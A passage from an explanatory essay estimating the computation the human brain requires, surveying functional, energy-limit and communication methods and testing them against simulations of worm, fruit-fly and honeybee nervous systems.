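The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Most of that computation happens in the first layer, which processes the image and which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, simulating a million ganglion cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Batty and colleagues modelled primate cells in 2017 with a different network that takes about 10⁸ FLOP/s. If every ganglion cell required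 its own copy, simulating the retina would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling these two results up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The estimates differ partly because Moravec asked how much arithmetic it takes to find edges and movement, while these networks have to predict the activity of individual cells. The researchers were also trying to predict accurately, not to find the smallest network that would work. Carlsmith points out that image-recognition networks can process larger pictures, in colour, using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. They presumably detect edges along the way and then name the object, which the retina can't do.

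The seven-layer model of a single neuron had the same weakness, and a much smaller model later did much the same job. Nobody has shown that the retina networks can be made that much smaller, and they already leave out some of what the retina does, such as adapting to light. Carlsmith therefore treated them as weak evidence that the brain might need more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

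The functional method can also start from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compared this region with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network's top five labels include the right one 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. Each photograph takes about 10⁹ FLOP. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

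The next step is to estimate how much of the brain does the same job. The visual cortex contains very roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity is used for this kind of recognition, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's. He also assumes that a machine would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 to recognise images as well as a person in every respect. That comes to 10¹² FLOP/s, and dividing it by the share of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His lowest and highest assumptions give 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he calls the two main inputs "very made-up".

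The comparison has some basis. Networks trained only to label images develop units that respond to edges and curves, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues used such a network to predict the activity of neurons in monkey V1, an area that handles early visual processing. The network accounted for about half of the variation in activity that the images could explain.

But the images explained little of the neurons' activity. They accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons, and for an average of 28 per cent in that half. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, but some probably reflects other processing. In mice, V1 activity also varies with the animal's movements and with where it seems to think it is in a virtual maze.

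A program can therefore match people on a benchmark without doing everything a brain region does. ImageNet tests whether a program can choose among 1,000 labels. A person can probably recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, including specific ones such as a particular mug, and also sees how far away the mug is and how to pick it up. When Barbu and colleagues tested image-recognition programs on ObjectNet, which was designed to remove biases that help programs on other test sets, performance fell by 40 to 45 per cent. The estimate also depends on the task. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2.

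It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow does some of the work a horse can do, but that doesn't mean it must correspond to at least a millionth of the legs.

### Speech and translation

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) applies similar reasoning to other tasks. In Carlsmith's account of the calculations, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could use 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech about as accurately as a person. If the equivalent work takes more than 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain corresponds to less than 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation takes 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain corresponds to about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

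The research group AI Impacts (2015, later updated) reports Drexler's overall conclusion as less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's "basic functional capacity", which is an upper limit rather than a best guess. Drexler's results for speech and translation are lower than most of Carlsmith's for vision because he assigned larger shares of the brain to the tasks. He also made no allowance for human abilities that the programs lacked, while Carlsmith multiplied his classifier's computation by 10 to 1,000 to account for them.

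Even a rough comparison of this kind can be evidence against very high estimates. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would use more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that this much power would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on average computers, or about 10²² on more efficient graphics chips. A graphics chip of the time could already transcribe speech fairly well. If Krauss were right, that chip would have about 10⁻¹¹ of the brain's capacity, and Sandberg thought speech recognition must use a larger share of the brain than that.

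### How much computation do 20 watts allow?

The brain uses roughly 10 to 20 watts. A rule from physics called Landauer's principle limits how much information any device can erase with that energy. Suppose a computer sets a bit to 0 whether it was previously 0 or 1. Two possible states have become one, so the computer's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. The total entropy of the computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the computer has to release some heat. The smallest possible amount is:

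E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain releases its heat into the blood and skull, which are at about 310 K (37°C), so the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Dividing 20 watts by this energy gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Sandberg got 1.6 × 10²² from the same 20 watts because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. He states the same formula, but he probably calculated with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), since that gives his energy figure. His limit is 2.3 times too high, but this has little practical effect because both limits are far above most estimates of what the brain needs.

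The brain cannot use all of its 20 watts for computation. By rough estimates, about 40 per cent of its energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and lipids. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites Levy and Calvert (2021) for the estimate that about 95 per cent of neural energy goes to communication, which means moving signals from place to place, and only the remainder to computation. If that split applied to all 20 watts, one watt would be left for computation, and the limit would fall to about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

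The lower limit depends on what counts as communication and what counts as computation. A synapse, for example, both passes on a signal and weights it. Using the full 20 watts avoids this choice and gives a safer upper limit.

### Turning erasures into FLOP

An ordinary computer erases several bits per FLOP, so a limit on erasures per second allows fewer FLOPs per second. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so a limit of 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second allows about 9 × 10²⁰ such multiplications per second. Real multiplier circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps. An efficient digital design erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second.

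These are limits on a digital computer running on 20 watts at body temperature. Applying them to the brain takes two more assumptions:

- Each useful basic operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average.
- One FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

Neither follows from Landauer's principle. Carlsmith returns to his bridge analogy to explain why. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains no more than 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. But if it's made of steel, you can't work out from the amount of mortar how many bricks you need.

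The brain could in principle be like the steel bridge, because computation doesn't have to erase information. An adding circuit that keeps one of its inputs along with the sum erases no information, since subtraction recovers the other input. Computers built from such reversible steps could do long calculations while erasing very little. They would need extra memory and time, and extremely precise hardware that wastes almost no energy.

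Several experts told Carlsmith that the brain is unlikely to work this way. The physicist Jess Riedel gave the example of dodging a rock. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all the other information. The brain's hardware also looks far from reversible. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT of energy, while erasing one bit needs only 0.69 kT. Brain cells are warm and noisy, and they rely on the diffusion of chemicals, which always increases entropy.

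Christiano made a related argument based on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy used by cells. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them per second. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But he noted that if useful reversible operations were available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start.

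Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He found the arguments about hardware more convincing than those about algorithms, although the hardware arguments hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

The true figure could be much lower. Sandberg describes a simple neuron model that loses about one bit of information per spike. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, which is tens of billions of times below the limit. This estimate assumes that the simple model captures everything that matters.

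As a result, the limit excludes very few serious estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is among the highest recent estimates but still below 7 × 10²¹. They gave only an 80 per cent chance that an AI able to do nearly all valuable work would need computation within four orders of magnitude of their estimate for the brain, in either direction.

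The limit does matter for very detailed models. Sandberg considered running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at every synapse. With 8,000 synapses on each of 10¹¹ neurons, this would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. A 20-watt computer at body temperature could do this only if each operation erased at most about seven bits.

### Estimates from communication

Engineers also test how fast computers move data, because a processor can be left idle while it waits for data. In one test, the computer searches a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges. The score is the number of edges it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS).

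AI Impacts applied this measure to the brain by treating neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal. This gave 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The group then found that eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for every edge they could traverse. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

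The main weakness is the ratio, which describes machines built for scientific computing. Brains could have a very different balance between arithmetic and communication. A brain that did one FLOP's worth of work per spike at each synapse would have the same TEPS score but perform only 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Christiano suggested a different comparison, with NVIDIA's V100 chip. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances. The V100 moves about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. The chip communicates faster than the brain on both measures, so we might guess that it also computes at least as fast, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

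This reasoning treats performance on one measure as a sign of how good the design is overall. Carlsmith's analogy is that if two cooks make equally good cheesecake crusts, their fillings are probably about equally good too. But the brain does better on other measures. It uses less than a tenth of the V100's power and, if it stores memories in its synapses, holds thousands of times as much information. Carlsmith hadn't checked Christiano's figures and gave the communication method little weight.

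### Does slow behaviour mean little computation?

People take in far more information than they produce. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour produces about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. For example, a fast typist presses about ten keys per second, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. Meister had earlier suggested to Carlsmith a range of about 10 to 40 bits per second for various kinds of movement, and thought people often overestimate how sophisticated their tasks are.

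The brain could be doing a lot of computation despite its low rate of output, because that rate doesn't measure how much work went into choosing the output. The prime factors of RSA-240 total roughly 800 bits, and finding them took the equivalent of one 2.1-gigahertz processor core running for 900 years, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles. On average, the core produced less than a ten-millionth of a bit per second. Conversely, a program that prints random letters can produce more bits per second than any typist, with hardly any computation.

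The brain has to select a small amount of useful information from a very large supply. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina receives 36 billion bits per second and sends 20 million to the brain. A person may use all this to make a one-bit choice, such as whether to step left or right. The computation is in working out which choice is better. Learning and recognition add more computation, which may not affect behaviour until years later.

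Some experts think the limited information entering and leaving each neuron could still help show that its computation is simple. Carlsmith thought this might be a good argument, but nobody had given him a way to turn it into an estimate in FLOP/s.

### How independent are the methods?

The table compares the main results for the whole brain.

| Method | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | May count at the wrong level of detail |
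| Functional: retina (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ (10¹² to 10¹⁵ with other scaling) | Leaves out some of the retina's work, and the retina may be unrepresentative |
| Functional: retina (deep networks) | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | The networks may be much larger than necessary |
| Functional: visual cortex (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The share of the brain doing the task is a guess |
| Functional: speech and translation (Drexler) | Below 10¹⁵ | The share is again a judgement, and the programs lack some human abilities |
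| Limit (Landauer's principle) | At most about 7 × 10²¹ | Assumes that one FLOP can replace each erasure |
| Communication: TEPS (AI Impacts) | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Assumes that brains have the same balance as supercomputers |
| Communication: V100 (Christiano) | 10¹⁴ or less | Ignores the brain's advantages in memory and power |

All these results are compatible with part of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but that range covers four orders of magnitude, so this isn't strong confirmation. Some of these results also disagree with each other. The highest figure based on Moravec's retina estimate is a tenth of AI Impacts' lowest.

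The TEPS estimate is the least independent of the mechanistic method, because both start from the number of spikes crossing synapses each second. The main difference is that AI Impacts multiplies this number by 500 to 600 FLOP, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for transmitting the signal. If the brain has fewer synapses than researchers think, or its neurons fire less often, both estimates are too high.

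The functional method is more independent. It measures how much arithmetic a working program needs, so a mistake about dendrites or ion channels wouldn't affect that part of the calculation. But it also requires choosing what share of the brain does the same work as the program. Carlsmith chose the shares in his visual-cortex estimate himself, so the estimate's agreement with his mechanistic range is only a modest check on that range.

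The limit on erasures depends only on the brain's power and temperature, so it would be the same even if neuroscientists were completely wrong about how neurons compute. Converting the limit to FLOP/s makes it less independent, because the conversion assumes that one FLOP can do the work of a basic operation in the brain. Some of the experts who support that assumption also contributed to the other methods. Christiano, for example, contributed to the arguments about both energy and communication.

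The high estimates from deep networks also share a source of error, because both the retina figures and the seven-layer neuron model come from general-purpose networks that may be much larger than necessary.

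## What do worms, flies and bees show?

Researchers can partly test estimates of how much computation a brain needs by simulating the nervous systems of small animals, which they can't yet do for the human brain. They have mapped the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and both are small enough to simulate on ordinary hardware. If a model that uses roughly the estimated FLOP/s behaves like the animal, that supports the estimate. If it doesn't, either the estimate is too low or the model lacks something other than computation.

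### Running costs of three small animals

Carlsmith's mechanistic method works for any animal whose neurons and synapses someone has counted. Without a separate allowance for learning, the formula is:

FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first bracket covers spikes crossing synapses, and the second covers determining when a neuron fires. In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, Eleni Shor (2021) applied this formula to the honeybee, using central values of 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike and 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron. These values come from Carlsmith's ranges for humans. Shor was very unsure whether they suit bees, whose neurons may fire faster.

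The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. The wiring data in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* include 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which are electrical synapses. For the chemical synapses and the neurons, the formula gives:

Synapses: 6,393 × 0.3 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10⁴ FLOP/s

Neurons: 302 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s

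The total is about 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. Synapse counts differ between reconstructions, and *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses one with 20,589 chemical synapses. Using that count triples the synapse term but barely changes the total.

The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, according to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account by Eon Systems, a company that built a model from the map. Shor's figures for the honeybee, a million neurons and a billion synapses, come from a 2001 review by Menzel and Giurfa.

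| Animal | Synapse term (FLOP/s) | Neuron term (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 6,393 × 3 ≈ 2 × 10⁴ | 302 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10⁸ |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 5 × 10⁷ × 3 = 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁵ × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10⁹ × 3 = 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹² |

The last column uses the ends of Carlsmith's ranges, which are 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, and 100 to 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron. In the central estimates, working out when a neuron fires takes more arithmetic than transmitting spikes across synapses, because these animals have few synapses per neuron. The worm has about 20, the fly about 360 and the bee about 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in people.

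The first estimate for the worm is too low because most of its neurons don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does their effect on other cells, so a program can't wait for a spike before updating a synapse. Updating all 7,283 chemical synapses and gap junctions every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, would take about 7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. That is over 20 times the first estimate but still less than a millionth of what a V100 chip can do. Even the highest figure for the bee is about 1 per cent of the chip's capacity.

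### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. The worm has proved hard to model, even though it has so few neurons and so little arithmetic to do. OpenWorm, the project that Stephen Larson works on, has been trying to simulate the whole animal for over a decade. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. In 2023 the pair wrote that simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat, and concluded that something was missing "on the algorithm side".

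Their description is now too pessimistic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reports that by 2025, models built from the connectome and placed in a simulated body could reproduce specific behaviours. This is still far from everything a worm does. Work on small parts of the problem continues. For example, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) uses a chip designed to imitate spiking neurons.

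The main difficulty is that a connectome shows which neurons connect but not what the connections do. Researchers still lack electrical recordings to confirm which of the worm's chemical synapses excite the receiving cell and which inhibit it. They commonly assume that 26 neurons inhibit others, because those neurons release the chemical GABA. The data in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* contain 2,194 one-way chemical connections between pairs of neurons. If each could be either excitatory or inhibitory, there would be 2²¹⁹⁴ combinations, far too many to test. Some researchers instead predict whether each connection excites or inhibits from the genes active in the two neurons.

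The strength of each connection is also uncertain. Modellers often assume that it depends on the number of synapses, but a few synapses might have a large effect. The diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs over time, or how neuromodulators change that response. The diagram took decades to refine. The 2011 update by Lav Varshney and colleagues, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, added or corrected many connections but was still incomplete.

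Recording the neurons' activity supplies some of the missing information, but models with very different settings can produce the same activity. Experimenters learn more by switching on individual neurons and seeing which others respond. In the worm, measurements show that signals spread differently from what the anatomy predicts, according to a summary in Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Neuroscientists have proposed using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs.

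This suggests that the worm modellers lack measurements more than algorithms. Nobody has been able to measure all the settings needed to copy the worm's nervous system. An engineer who only wanted a machine that crawls wouldn't need those settings. The slow progress is therefore strong evidence that copying a nervous system is hard, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to match what it does.

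### What FlyWire made possible

The FlyWire map, which Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024, covers an adult fruit fly's brain down to single synapses. To make such a map, researchers cut the brain into very thin slices, image them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's errors. The data also include cell types and another program's predictions, based on the images, of which chemical each neuron releases. From these predictions, modellers can guess whether a neuron's synapses excite or inhibit other neurons.

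In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to model every neuron as an integrate-and-fire unit. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, and used the predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They chose the other settings in advance and didn't train the model to produce any behaviour.

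They then stimulated neurons in the model and looked at which others fired. When they activated neurons that taste sugar, they identified cells that a fly needs to start feeding. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae led them to a circuit for grooming the antennae. They tested predictions in living flies, partly by using light to switch on chosen neurons and watching what the flies did. Minnick and colleagues report that experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

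The 2024 model had no body, and its successful predictions were about neurons and about how real flies would react when researchers activated those neurons. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* wrongly described this result as predicting a simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

In another 2024 paper, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system as a network of 64 cell types, repeated across the visual field to make tens of thousands of neurons. They took the connections between cells from the connectome and trained the unknown settings on a visual task. The trained network predicted how identified neurons in the motion-detection system would respond. The wiring and the task together were therefore enough to work out some properties that the images of the brain don't show.

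### Putting a fly's brain in a simulated body

A brain's output changes what the animal senses next, so a fuller test needs a body and surroundings. In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. He called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

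*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses the word "emulation" only for a model that produces the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out.

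The company's own account of the fly is more cautious than the announcement. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, such as those that taste sugar.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates which neurons fire in response.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward".
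4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

The controllers, which other software learned by imitating real flies, produce the walking. Eon Systems set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It used only a handful of these neurons, although a fly has more than 1,000 that carry signals down from the brain. The virtual fly has a working model of vision, but the account calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. The account also says that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

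We can compare this with driving a car. As Eon Systems points out, someone who sees only the steering wheel and pedals can predict much of the car's motion without modelling the engine. But a realistic-looking drive doesn't show that the model of the driver is right. The useful evidence here is whether the brain model activates the appropriate command neurons, and Shiu's team had already shown much of that without connecting the model to a body.

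In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a model to show how misleading realistic movement can be. They connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly's body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, and rewarded it for matching the movements of real flies.

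The combination walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons could have worked as well as the worm connectome. The eLife editors found the evidence for the paper's basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses. The preprint appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

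### A test without training

A better test keeps the body's controls simple and compares the real wiring with scrambled wiring. Minnick and colleagues did this with a newer map that covers the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs. Their model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept every neuron setting from Shiu's model and did no training. Fixed rules converted odours and approaching objects into sensory activity, and converted leg motor neuron activity into steps.

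Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour behind walls. The results were:

| Version | Average number of sources reached (out of 32) |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Scrambled wiring | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The scrambled network kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but changed which neurons it connected to. The network's poor performance is good evidence that the measured wiring carries useful information from the odour sensors to the neurons that steer. Sensory feedback also mattered, since the successful fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources when the researchers switched off its senses and replayed its leg commands.

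The result for the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning about odours, is less surprising. The researchers' rule used the mushroom body's output to steer, so disabling the mushroom body removed much of the steering. The rule also differs from how a real fly turns. In the simulated body, more activity in the leg motor neurons on one side turns the fly away from that side. In the model, activating a steering neuron called DNa02 raises activity on the neuron's own side, but a real fly turns towards that side when DNa02 is activated.

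Before adding the body, the researchers tested 15 pathways with known effects. Seven passed every test, including sugar activating a feeding neuron, bitter tastes suppressing it, and approaching objects activating an escape neuron called the giant fibre. In general, a group of neurons could drive its target if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of the target's input.

Some of the model's failures come from what the map leaves out. In a real fly, the giant fibre makes a motor neuron fire partly through electrical synapses. The map includes only 13 chemical synapses between them, and in the model these weren't enough to make the motor neuron fire. After the researchers added an electrical connection by hand, the motor neuron fired in response to the giant fibre. The map also contains wrong guesses about whether neurons excite or inhibit others. A large neuron called APL normally inhibits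 the mushroom body's main cells, but the image-based prediction classed it as excitatory.

The model's response to odours was wrong too. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour. In the unadjusted model, 68 per cent responded, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers got a realistic response by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent. With that change, the simulated fly could learn to avoid a particular odour.

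This is the closest thing so far to a test of the formula for running compute on a whole insect. The formula's central value of 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron is about what a program needs to update an integrate-and-fire neuron every millisecond. For this larger map, the formula gives 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. A model of roughly that size can find an odour, with some help from the researchers' steering rule. Nobody has shown that it is enough for flight, courtship or the rest of a fly's behaviour.

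Public demonstrations in September 2026 added little to this evidence. After researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, people online connected fly models to video games such as *Doom*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations he could trace to a source didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a model that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

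### Could the same approach work for a mouse?

Eon Systems hopes to emulate a mouse brain next. According to Futurism, a mouse has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly, which would be about 7 × 10⁷. If each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, as in people, the formula gives:

Synapses: (7 × 10¹⁰ to 7 × 10¹¹) × 3 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Neurons: 7 × 10⁷ × 10⁴ = 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

The total of about 10¹² to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s is at most 3 per cent of a V100's capacity. Researchers have run simplified networks, such as CerebroSim, at about the scale of the human brain. But a network can have the right number of neurons without having any particular animal's connections, so running one is little evidence that anyone can reproduce a mouse's behaviour.

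Getting the data is harder. In its summary, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes completed connectomes only for worms and flies. People still need to correct the tracing in several maps of larval zebrafish. The zebrafish work has cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron to about $100, from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map. At $100 each, 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of even a small mammal's brain can take up around 10¹⁸ bytes.

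Recording neurons' activity is further behind than mapping their wiring. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse's cortex, less than 2 per cent of the neurons in its brain. According to the report, recordings of single cells are unlikely to catch up with wiring maps in the foreseeable future, so modellers will need better ways to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules.

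### Would complete data be enough to understand a brain?

Someone who knew every connection in a nervous system and could record every neuron might still not know how it works. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's *Donkey Kong* example. Engineers already know how the chip works, so they could check whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would lead to the right explanation.

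They had a map of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and a simulator that gave the state of every transistor and wire. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Then they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

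The transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and a game fails to start if it needs a broken circuit. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular images. But these transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but didn't explain how the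 chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Brains are slower and far more parallel than the chip, and they evolved rather than being engineered. The experiments covered only the chip starting up each game. Simpler tasks that used one part of the chip at a time might have revealed more, though such tasks are very hard to find for a brain. Even so, the chip should have been easier to study than an animal, because it has only one type of transistor, its behaviour isn't random, and no data were missing.

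The wiring map was still useful, because the simulator depended on it. With a good enough map, researchers can copy a system they don't understand. But copying can waste computation. The simulator tracked every transistor and was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, although the original chip ran them easily. A programmer who doesn't know that a group of transistors is an adder has no obvious way to replace it with a single addition. Similarly, a faithful model of a fly might need far more FLOP/s than a program that did the fly's tasks by a method we understood.

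### Bees and an image classifier

Another way to test the estimates, which needs no connectome, is to give an animal and a machine the same kind of task and compare how much computation each uses. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, suggested that computer vision programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Shor, then an intern there, examined the claim.

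For the bees, Shor used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then flew into a second chamber, from which it could see four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. The tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. Later the bees had to choose a different picture of the same kind, a task they had not been trained on. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They did no better when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so Shor suspected that poor eyesight limited their accuracy. Shor estimated from the maze's dimensions and the sharpness of bee vision that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of only 20 × 20 pixels.

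The machine was a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues that learns new categories from one example each. Given pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, it chose correctly among five categories 72.8 per cent of the time. Shor calculated that the bees' score would fall to about 55 per cent with five choices. The network was therefore more accurate, but two of the bees' categories looked very similar, which probably made their task harder.

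Shor estimated the network's computation from a similar one that uses 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a larger picture. Adjusting for the number of layers and pixels gave about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, the calculation was:

1. The whole brain's running cost is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. The mushroom bodies, which Shor took to do most of the relevant work, contain a third of the brain's neurons, giving about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
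3. Choosing a picture takes about five seconds, giving 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

On these figures, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the network. Five seconds is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long the choice took. The bee's computation per second is even less certain. With the low and high values in the table of computation per second, the bee would use between about 17 and 90,000 times as much as the network.

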